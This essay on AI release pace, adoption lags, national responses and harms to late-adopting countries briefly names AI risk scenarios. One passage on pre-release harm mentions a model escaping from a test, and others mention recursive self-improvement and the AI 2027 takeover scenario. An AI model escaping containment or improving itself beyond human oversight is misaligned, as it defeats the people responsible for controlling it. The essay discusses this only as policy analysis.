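These figures describe different stages of adoption. The internet took 20 years to go from first use in rich countries to wide use in poorer ones, while ChatGPT took six months to go from launch to a certain share of visits. About three-quarters of the world's people live in middle-income countries, so a small minority of people there could produce half the visits. More than two years after the launch, fewer than 6 percent of internet users in these countries had adopted ChatGPT.

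Usage lags allow a fairer comparison. In 2002 the average country's usage lag for the internet was nearly half the internet's age. In mid-2026 ChatGPT was three and a half years old, and the South was perhaps two to two and a half years behind the North, more than half of ChatGPT's age. The two measures aren't identical, since one averages countries and the other averages people. Generative AI's lag would also be a smaller share of its age if counted from GPT-2 in 2019. But a short lag for a young technology is weak evidence of fast catching up, as it was for the internet in 2002.

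The absolute level of use is better evidence of speed. Nearly a fifth of the world's working-age people used generative AI three and a half years after ChatGPT's launch. By contrast, nine years after web browsers appeared, internet use in many countries was still lower than it had been in the United States at the start.

AI was able to spread this fast because many people already had smartphones and internet access. Its spread may therefore slow once it has reached most of them. According to the World Bank, about 900 million people in sub-Saharan Africa are offline. They will need internet access before they can use AI, unless someone makes it work by voice call or text message.

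### Does using AI lead countries to adapt?

In the United Arab Emirates, preparation for AI began before widespread use, which doesn't fit the theory that people adapt to AI by using it. According to Microsoft, the country appointed an AI minister and launched a national AI strategy in 2017, five years before ChatGPT. It has also used AI in public services for years. In the second quarter of 2026, 73 percent of its working-age people used AI, the highest share in the world. Policy may have led to use in South Korea as well, where Microsoft lists government policy among the causes of the surge in use.

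In Rwanda, only about 6 percent of working-age people used AI in the first half of 2025, by Microsoft's estimate. Yet according to the World Bank, it is the only one of the world's 25 low-income countries to have published a national AI strategy. More than 80 countries worldwide had published one by mid-2026. Rwanda's government started planning before AI use was widespread there, though publishing a strategy is far from carrying it out.

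Institutions can also change in countries where few people use AI. Microsoft put AI use in Kenya at about 8 percent in early 2025. Kenya's judiciary uses AI to assign more than 10,000 cases a year to over 1,500 mediators, which has helped reduce a backlog. This kind of adaptation helps a society get more good from AI, but it doesn't protect Kenyans from people who use AI against them.

Rules and awareness seem to be more common where use is higher. The World Bank finds that government guidelines and licences for generative AI are rare in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. It also finds that teachers in richer countries worry more about the risks of AI in education, perhaps because more of their pupils already use it. Basic digital skills follow the same pattern. Microsoft reports that 70 percent of people in the Global North have them, compared with 48 percent in the Global South.

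Wealth could explain all of this. Rich countries can pay for training, lawyers and faster internet, so they would have both more AI users and more rules even if neither led to the other. It would be more useful to compare countries with similar incomes but very different AI use.

Surveys of trust in AI can't replace that comparison. In a 2025 survey that Microsoft cites, trust in AI was 67 percent in the United Arab Emirates and 32 percent in the United States. High trust may mean that a government has introduced AI well, but it may also mean that people are slower to suspect a cloned voice.

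### Would free access help?

The clearest test of free access so far came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable open-weight model and a free chatbot. Misra and colleagues found that over the following months, AI use in China rose from 8 to 20 percent of working-age people, while American use stayed at around 25 percent. Microsoft estimates that people in Africa use DeepSeek two to four times as much as people in other regions.

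Price only partly explains DeepSeek's spread in China and Africa. American companies' services face restrictions in China, and Chinese firms promoted DeepSeek in Africa through telecom companies. Still, not needing a credit card must have helped many people. Free access doesn't help people without a device or a connection, and rising phone prices make devices harder to get.

Whether free access gives a country more time to adapt depends on how its officials learn about AI, as with Country B in the worked example. If they learn only from local use, earlier adoption gives them earlier warning and more time to prepare for harm that doesn't depend on local use. If they already learn by watching other countries, earlier adoption gives them no extra warning, and harm from local use arrives sooner.

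Free access can also mislead people about AI. A Korean who tried GPT-3.5 when it was the best free model and saw it fail at Korean may have concluded that AI was a toy, even though paying customers could already use better models. If free models remain well behind the best ones, people who rely on them will get an out-of-date warning of what AI can do.

### Would small AI help?

The World Bank advises developing countries to "adopt and adapt, then advance". Here "adapt" means changing an AI system to suit local conditions, which is narrower than the sense of adaptation used so far. Most countries can't afford to build frontier models, so the Bank recommends small AI, meaning cheap, task-specific tools that can run on ordinary phones or with poor connections.

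Countries have good reasons not to import AI unchanged. A tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. Another tool, for detecting a diabetic eye disease, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training data.

Some small AI tools have produced impressive results:

- **Nuru** runs on a phone without a connection, and was better than agricultural advisers at diagnosing diseased leaves.
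- **PROMPTS**, a chatbot for mothers in Kenya, increased their knowledge and led them to seek care more often, in a randomised trial across 40 health facilities.
- **Rori** teaches maths by text message in Ghana. Pupils who used it for an hour a week over eight months gained nearly a full year of learning, at a cost of about $5 each.

A year's worth of maths learning for $5 would be worth having in a poor country, regardless of its effect on AI safety. But these successes were picked from thousands of pilot projects, and the World Bank acknowledges there is little definitive evidence of benefits at scale. It finds that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure the technology's effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care.

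Small AI also gives people little warning about stronger models. A farmer who uses AI to diagnose a diseased leaf learns nothing about voice cloning or agents that break into computers. The local people who build and test such tools may learn more. If some of them later advise ministries or work for banks, they could shorten the time their country needs to respond. The World Bank's examples measure health, farming and learning, not response time.

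These projects depend on models that others have built and released. Local developers can adapt open models such as Qwen and Llama without paying to train one from scratch. But the World Bank finds that the share of notable new models that are open has been falling since 2020. A clinic could keep running an old open model for years, though its staff would be learning from a system that fell further behind the most advanced models each year.

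## Are the steps between AI releases long enough to adapt to?

Anthropic set three records for publicly available AI in five months of 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 around 9 June, Fable 5.1 around 1 September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, leaving gaps of about 84 and 69 days. The first two dates are calculated from day counts in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compares models on a common scale. Whether the steps are long enough depends on who has to respond and how many releases ahead they can foresee the problem. A bank can change how it checks callers in ten weeks, but few parliaments can pass a law that quickly.

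### How fast the models change

Anthropic had kept a similar pace the previous winter, releasing Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Its rivals release models on their own schedules. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that a new Google model had tied Fable 5.1 on an index of general capability, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place with another Anthropic model. Anyone who wants to keep up with the frontier therefore has to follow at least three companies, which together release new models more often than every two and a half months.

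Trager's condition for iterative deployment was that releases should be very frequent and the changes between them minor. Releases are frequent, but the changes look less minor. In a pilot experiment, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or Fable 5, which came out about four months apart (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This was a single task in a small trial, so the speed-up of 1.8 times may not hold for other work.

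METR also tracks a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. According to Cotra, they doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025.

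The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could make any one horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also change if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested. Models improve fastest at software, so a tenfold gain there doesn't mean a tenfold gain in running a fraud or growing a virus.

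### How fast institutions respond

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The comparison fits only some institutions.

Australia's schools responded to ChatGPT fairly quickly. Most Australian states banned it in public schools in early 2023. That October, the country's education ministers agreed on a national framework for using generative AI in schools, which they planned to review every 12 months. It took effect at the start of the 2024 school year, 14 months after ChatGPT's release. The framework sets out principles on matters such as privacy and fairness, and writing principles is much easier than redesigning exams.

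The European Union took more than five years to get from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models with fines. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the draft had no specific rules for these models. In December 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release, negotiators agreed on a text that did. The Act entered into force in August 2024, the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. Many of the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were also due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them.

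The AI Act is among the better evidence for Altman's claim, because ChatGPT's public release seems to have changed a major law before much stronger models arrived. The case isn't clear-cut, though, because some European governments were already working on rules for general-purpose AI before the release.

Vietnam, which the World Bank then classed as a lower-middle-income country, passed an AI law in December 2025 that took effect in March 2026, five months before the European Commission could fine makers of general-purpose models. Like the EU's law, it sorts AI systems by risk, and having an example to follow probably helped. Systems already in use got another 12 months to comply, or 18 in health, education and finance.

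| Response | Date | Months after ChatGPT | Releases in that time, at one every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's school framework takes effect | January 2024 | 14 | 6 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models apply | August 2025 | 32 | 13 |
| Vietnam's AI law takes effect | March 2026 | 39 | 16 |
| The Commission can enforce the EU rules | August 2026 | 44 | 18 |

The last column counts how many models a single company would release during each response if it kept up Anthropic's recent pace. An institution that responds as fast as Australia's education ministers would need its warning six releases before the dangerous model, and one as slow as the EU would need it 18 releases before. Counting from ChatGPT's release is generous to these institutions, because anyone who took OpenAI's 2019 warnings about GPT-2 seriously could have started more than three years earlier.

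Vietnam shows that a lower-income country needn't be slow to legislate, but it's unusual. Among the poorest countries, only Rwanda has even a national AI strategy. The African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection in June 2014, and it came into force nine years later, in June 2023, after 15 countries had ratified it. At the current pace, a company would release more than 40 models in that time.

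Fast responses can also be bad. South Korea announced AI textbooks in 2023 and put them in classrooms in March 2025. Five months later its parliament revoked their status as official textbooks, after complaints from teachers and parents.

The second response to a technology may be much faster than the first. Under the AI Act, the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can change that threshold without a new law. It can also ask a company for information, or fine it, in far less time than the Act took to write. If releases since 2022 have led countries to set up bodies with such powers, those releases may have given the countries more time to adapt by making future responses faster. A country without such a body starts from the beginning with each release.

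Some responses, such as software patches, need no new law. Landolt and colleagues assumed that a patch takes nine weeks to reach all users, which just fits between two of Anthropic's releases.

### Do releases tell people what is coming?

A warning six releases ahead helps only if people can use today's model to predict roughly what the sixth will do. Professional and amateur forecasters try to do this, and they have had every public model to learn from. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of their forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

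Superforecasters, who have the best record at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most. On FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, he expected models to score 32 percent at the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. They reached 40 percent at the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open math problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

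When AI capabilities arrive earlier than forecast, societies have less time to adapt than they planned for. A ministry that had trusted Todd's FrontierMath forecast and planned to be ready for models at that level by 2030 would have been more than three years late.

Few people overestimated how fast AI would progress. The best-known overestimate is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development within about two years. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75 percent.

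There are two reasons not to conclude that public releases teach people nothing. First, Todd corrected two mistakes by the end of 2025, which he could do only because he had results from newer models to check himself against. Early that year, he hadn't known whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, and he had treated a rise in test scores from 2 to 4 percent as a smaller step than one from 10 to 20. He says his forecasts were more accurate after he corrected these mistakes. Second, no one knows how badly the forecasters would have done if the labs had released nothing.

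Even experienced forecasters can misjudge how fast AI is improving. Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She called her forecast much too conservative when, soon afterwards, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at around 12 hours, up from five for Opus 4.5. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. An education ministry is unlikely to know how large the latest step was if a specialist with the best data can't tell.

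Forecasters did better on the economy. Most expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and Todd agrees that there haven't been any. A government that mainly worries about mass unemployment has lost less time to bad forecasts than one that worries about cyberattacks.

### Stronger models inside the labs

Labs use new models themselves before releasing them, and may never release some. Raschka's comparison covers only public models, and he points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

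Using a model internally before release shortens the public's warning only if the harm can start inside the lab. Suppose a lab uses every model internally for four months before releasing it. If a harm requires customers, such as fraudsters who pay for access, the warning is no shorter, because the weak model and the dangerous one both come out four months later. But a model can also do harm before its release, by escaping from a test or being stolen. That harm can happen up to four months before the dangerous model comes out, while the public still gets its warning only when the weak model does. This can shorten the warning by four months, which is longer than the recent gap between Anthropic's releases.

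An outside inspection in October 2026 gave some idea of how much AI progress the public doesn't see. Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up its research, and METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Tom Davidson, who studies whether AI could accelerate its own development, had the same access to public models as everyone else. After reading the findings, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was already much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised.

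So inspections can warn people about things that releases don't show, but this warning was incomplete. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, but the redactions leave a government that wants to judge the evidence for itself with little beyond METR's conclusions. A government with its own inspectors could ask to see more, but few countries have inspectors, and late adopters are the least likely to have them.

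If a lab delays a model's release out of caution but does not delay its own use of the model, the public falls further behind what the lab can do. Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models, and it also held back one model from full use inside the company.

### Do releases speed up the race?

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, discussed a more basic objection in a March 2023 response to Altman's essay on AGI. He compared the essay to an excellent statement on climate change from an oil company that keeps drilling. The objection is that ChatGPT set off a race among technology companies and so brought dangerous AI closer. If releases bring the danger forward by more than the warning they give, society has less time to adapt.

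The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a similar case against Anthropic. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a leading company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that this requires Anthropic to race towards superintelligence, which leads others to race too. He thinks Anthropic's safety standards are "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think getting rivals to copy them justifies the race. He adds that a company can set an example from second place.

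Amodei concedes part of this, writing that being ahead "also accelerates the field", but he answers that leaders have more influence. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice drew them to Anthropic. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times. That's a plausible way for good practices to spread, though the evidence is his own account.

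Altman gave a different answer in the 2023 essay. He preferred AI to arrive early and improve slowly, partly because there would be less of a "compute overhang". The worry is that if labs wait while the world keeps making chips, the first lab to resume could use all of them at once, and AI would improve in a sudden jump. This argument is weaker now, because the success of ChatGPT and its successors attracted enormous sums for new data centres. Early release has therefore probably increased the supply of computing power as well as using it.

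The other common reply is that a rival would have released something similar soon anyway. This is hard to test because it's hard to work out what would have happened without ChatGPT. The doubling time for time horizons has fallen since 2025, which fits the race objection, but AI's help with research could also explain it. I would be surprised if the releases hadn't sped up AI development at all, but no one has a good estimate of how much.

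Whatever the size of the effect, a faster race brings a harm sooner to every country it can reach, but only countries that act on the early releases benefit from the warning. A country that adopts AI late and whose officials aren't watching those releases would be better off if the labs had kept their models private and the danger had come later.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology companies' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and was preparing to sell shares, and argues that such a company shouldn't set the pace for everyone else.

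### Does slow adoption give people time?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people pay too much attention to model releases. A new model changes little until companies build products with it, people start using them and organisations rearrange their work around them. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They stressed in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable.

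On this view, societies have time to adapt because adoption is slow, however short the gap between releases. American factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors, and their owners would have had just as long if inventors had brought out a better motor every ten weeks. The forecasts that Todd scored fit this view well. Models improved much faster than most people expected, but the economy changed about as little as they expected.

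In an update to this argument, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they still expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast society is transformed. In their example, AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, so someone has to work out how to test drugs more quickly. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where a computer can check the answer and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

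This argument is strong for harms that come from people using AI. If pupils learn less because they let chatbots do their homework, the damage grows as the habit spreads, and schools can respond as it does. The same goes for many jobs. Even for these harms, societies have less time to adapt than they had with electricity, because a chatbot doesn't require a new building.

The argument is much weaker for harms that don't require wide adoption. A gang that clones voices needs only one good model and a list of phone numbers, and doesn't have to wait for hospitals, courts or factories to reorganise. Criminals also need time to recruit people, learn new tools and launder money, but the quickest gang can do a lot of damage before the average one catches up.

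The slowness that Narayanan and Kapoor describe also affects defenders. A hospital that takes five years to use AI well may take just as long to secure its computers against AI, for many of the same reasons, such as old equipment, tight budgets, and staff who have no time for training. The delay in using AI can offset the delay in defending against it, but only if the harm depends on local use.

Kapoor and colleagues seem to accept much of this. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to rely on making models safe or restricting who gets them. They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks and want it to become central. Slow adoption gives a society time to build resilience against some harms, but the society has to be ready for others before most of its people have noticed the technology.

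### How long is the adaptation buffer?

The lag between frontier and open-weight models gives a rough measure of Toner's adaptation buffer, since a capability is widely available once anyone can download it. For each major open-weight model, Raschka counted the days since a public closed model had first reached the same score:

| Open-weight model | Days behind when its weights came out |
|---|---|
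| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

The buffer by this measure is two to six months, with no clear trend since 2024. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was still Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, whose score Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* cites a similar estimate from a Mozilla report.

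The gap is wider in hacking ability, which matters more for many harms. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models on an index of cyber skills compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Seven months is enough for a software company to fix the flaws that a new model can find, and for a bank to retrain its staff. It is half the time Australia needed for its school framework, and less than a fifth of the time between ChatGPT's release and the Vietnamese law. If an institution needs new legislation before it can act, the buffer will probably end while the legislation is still being debated.

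The buffer ends at the same time everywhere, since people in Lagos can download a model on the same day as people in London, but it starts later in countries that take longer to notice a problem. The invented Country B took 18 months to notice a problem abroad, so a seven-month buffer would have ended 11 months before its officials knew there was anything to prepare for.

Toner's better idea may be to forecast a capability before it appears, so that societies can start adapting earlier. Todd's results suggest that general forecasts would often come too late. Tests for one specific danger may work better. In February 2025, OpenAI warned about biological threats in its Deep Research documentation. A government that began work then would have had 22 months by December 2026, enough for something like the Australian framework but not for the AI Act. The warning could give that much time because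 OpenAI identified the danger before the capability had fully arrived.

### A wait before models help build their successors

In November 2026 Amodei proposed slowing the development of models instead. A company that trains a model much more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could make the wait substantially longer. He wants to prevent recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds a better one with little human involvement or understanding.

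Eli Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of a 60-to-90-day wait for every improvement. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027.

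The delay would be short compared with the time any of the laws described above took. Five months is about a third of the time Australia's schools needed, and about a ninth of the time between ChatGPT's release and the Commission gaining the power to fine. Country B, which was 30 months late for harm without use, would still be at least 25 months late.

But a delay, unlike a warning, helps people who aren't paying attention. The dangerous model would arrive later even if Country B's officials didn't notice or respond to anything. So, month for month, slowing down helps late adopters more than a release they may not learn from.

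The public would also learn nothing from the wait alone, because a lab could keep the model private for all 90 days. Patel's proposal requires public access during the wait, so people would get a warning as well as a delay.

Anthropic will start by waiting 14 days, as an experiment, rather than the 60 Amodei recommended, though he says the period may grow. Lifland estimates that keeping to 14 days would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. The mathematician Olle Häggström called the promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down a little doesn't help and the driver has to stop. The Straits Times took the gap between the two periods as a sign of pressure from investors, which roughly fits the race objection.

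Even a short delay can help an organisation that is ready to use it. Anthropic put off training its next AI model by at least six weeks, and Amodei says this helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. But Lifland's model suggests that the postponement will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime.

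A much longer wait would probably need agreement between countries. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei opposes a pause, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. The best Chinese open-weight model is about three months behind the frontier, so American companies that slowed down alone by much more than that could expect others to overtake them.

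## Can AI harm people in places that hardly use it?

AI can harm people who have never used it by replacing work they do for foreign clients, helping scammers who phone them, spreading propaganda in the news they read, or raising the price of devices that need the same chips as AI data centres. Adopting AI late doesn't prevent these harms. The effect on phone prices is the best measured so far. For jobs, fraud and propaganda, it is much harder to tell how much of the damage AI has caused.

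### Work sold abroad

If an American bank replaces its call centre in Manila with a chatbot, the staff lose their jobs whether or not anyone in the Philippines uses AI. The country's outsourcing industry answers calls and does office work for foreign companies. In 2025 it employed about 1.9 million people, about 4 percent of the country's workers, but its $40 billion in revenue equalled roughly 8 percent of GDP.

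Call centres and related services still added roughly 60,000 workers in 2025, reaching 1.68 million, according to the economist JC Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). He cautions that totals like these can't isolate AI's effect, because companies may have cut some jobs while creating others, and might have hired more people without AI.

The industry expects to need fewer new workers than it once planned. Its trade association had aimed for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, which would have required growth of about 9.6 percent a year. Its new best case is 2.14 million, or about 4 percent a year. Punongbayan thinks the old target was partly too ambitious. But the association also expects revenue of $43.3 billion to $50.5 billion in 2028, according to *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026). If jobs and revenue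 both reach their best cases, revenue will grow about twice as fast as jobs, and each worker will bring in 12 percent more in 2028 than in 2025.

AI can also make these workers more valuable. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied about 5,000 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines, as their employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 percent more problems an hour, and the least experienced improved most. An outsourcing company could use this gain to win more clients or serve the same clients with fewer people.

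If companies choose the second option, young people will probably notice the effects first. Punongbayan cites a Stanford study of American payrolls, which found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had lagged behind that of their peers, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers don't claim that AI caused this. In Manila, a similar change could leave graduates without a first job even while total employment rose.

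India's technology industry is about three times as large. Nasscom, its trade association, estimated that the industry added 126,000 jobs in the year to March 2025, an increase of about 2 percent, to reach 5.8 million. Revenue grew by about 5 percent. That July, Tata Consultancy Services, the country's largest software services company, announced about 12,000 job cuts, or 2 percent of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a mismatch of skills and denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason. As in the Philippines, the slower growth in jobs fits the theory that AI is reducing the need for staff, but doesn't prove it.

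Estimates for whole economies suggest that AI could disrupt a smaller share of jobs in poorer countries. In the International Labour Organization's *Generative AI and Jobs*, Gmyrek, Berg and Bescond (2023) estimated that AI could automate 5.5 percent of jobs in high-income countries, but only 0.4 percent in low-income ones. In 2024, the International Monetary Fund used a broader measure that also counts jobs AI could assist, and classed 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies as exposed to AI, compared with 26 percent in low-income countries. The difference exists mostly because people in the poorest countries are more likely to farm, build or sell in markets than to work at a desk.

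These estimates are consistent with the worry about outsourcing, because a national average can be low even when one industry that brings in a lot of foreign money is very exposed. The averages also leave out people who depend on that industry indirectly, such as those who sell lunch outside a call centre. They also can't count jobs that are never created. For example, an African country may hope to build a call-centre industry like the Philippines', but AI may take over the work first.

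Using little AI doesn't protect workers in this case, and may expose them if their foreign competitors use it well. The Philippines has at least had four years since ChatGPT's release to prepare. The outgoing head of the trade association says the industry has moved from adding staff to building skills in AI and higher-value work (Newsbytes.PH, *IT-BPM roadmap puts AI skills, higher-value services at center of 2028 push*, 2026). This is decent evidence for Altman's claim, since an industry in a late-adopting country changed its plans before suffering large losses. Whether the retraining will lead to jobs is still unknown. American proposals to move call centres back to the United States could also reduce Philippine employment, which would make AI's effect even harder to measure.

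### Fraud against people new to digital payments

A fraudster needs a victim who can send money by phone. AI makes the fraud easier. It can write fluently in a language the fraudster doesn't speak, copy a relative's voice from a short recording, and keep up conversations with many people at once.

Experiments suggest that AI can write effective phishing emails. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 101 volunteers. About 12 percent clicked the link in an ordinary spam email, compared with 54 percent for emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails from human experts also achieved 54 percent. The trial was small and measured clicks, not money lost, but it shows that AI can do at almost no cost what used to take a skilled person's time.

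People new to digital payments may be easier to deceive because they have less sense of what a normal request looks like. The World Bank estimated that in India alone, more than 80 million adults made their first digital payment to a shop after the pandemic began.

India's Home Ministry publishes totals from a national portal where victims report cybercrime. They can be compared with payments made through UPI, the country's instant payment system:

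| India | 2023 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime complaints | 1.60 million | 2.27 million | +42% |
| Reported losses (rupees) | 75 billion | 228 billion | +206% |
| Number of UPI payments | 118 billion | 172 billion | +46% |
| Value of UPI payments (rupees) | 183 trillion | 247 trillion | +35% |

Complaints grew at about the same rate as payments, as we might expect if more people were paying digitally and the risk of each payment stayed the same. But losses tripled, so the average loss per complaint roughly doubled. Fraudsters seem to have become better at taking large sums, or at choosing victims with more money.

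AI could have contributed to this, but the totals don't show which cases involved it. One fast-growing scheme, called "digital arrest", hardly needs AI. A man in a police uniform makes a video call, accuses the victim of a crime, and keeps them on the line until they pay. The government counted about 124,000 cases of this and related crimes in 2024, three times as many as in 2022. These cases accounted for less than a tenth of that year's losses.

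In Brazil, fraud losses on Pix, the central bank's instant payment system, grew only a little faster than payments. The bank recorded losses of about 4.9 billion reais in 2024, up 70 percent in a year, while the value of payments rose by just over half. Losses came to about two centavos for every 100 reais sent. Brazil may have been better protected, though the two countries count fraud differently.

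Brazil also adopted a defence that should work against voice cloning, though it was responding to a different crime. In 2021, after robbers had begun forcing people to send money by Pix, the central bank limited night-time transfers between individuals to 1,000 reais by default. The same limit applies when a fraudster clones a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. The central bank could set this limit without using AI or waiting for a warning about it.

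People are exposed to this kind of fraud only if they have digital money, whether or not they use chatbots. The danger therefore rises when they get mobile money or a payment app, which may happen years before they use AI.

### A Russian campaign in Latin America

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind a Russian influence campaign in Latin America, which it called Dark Clark. The operators controlled a research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study India's relations with Latin America. Under the false name Mia Clark, they hired local researchers and paid their salaries. OpenAI believes these researchers did not know they were working for Russians. It found more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research.

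The campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation, though some of it seemed designed to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and emailed schools instructions to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom Moscow uses to portray Ukraine as a Nazi state. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that, according to the operators, some schools obeyed and sent back photographs. It also reports that stories accusing Ukraine of spreading extremism then appeared in the Peruvian and Polish media, and that a Polish member of the European Parliament responded to one of them.

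The operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. Some of their false claims spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

OpenAI rated the campaign 5 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, the highest rating it has given any campaign it reported disrupting. As Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* explains, a campaign at level 1 stays within one community or platform, and one at level 6 leads to a policy change or other concrete action, such as violence. None of the five campaigns in an earlier OpenAI report scored above 2.

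But the rating measures the reach of the whole campaign, and AI may have added little to it. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, and in most cases OpenAI didn't see them use it to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). Some of those reports exaggerated the campaign's success. OpenAI concluded that the Russian campaign and a similar Iranian one "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. OpenAI has an interest in playing down AI's role, and it can't see what the operators did with other companies' models. Still, hiring real researchers and impersonating officials are old techniques.

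The Iranian operators had more success with articles than with mass-produced comments. The batches of social media comments they wrote with ChatGPT attracted few likes or replies. They also used it to polish articles and pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 pieces in about a dozen outlets under the names of seven fake journalists. One of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers. AI seems to have helped more by reducing the work that patient deception takes than by letting them flood the internet with text.

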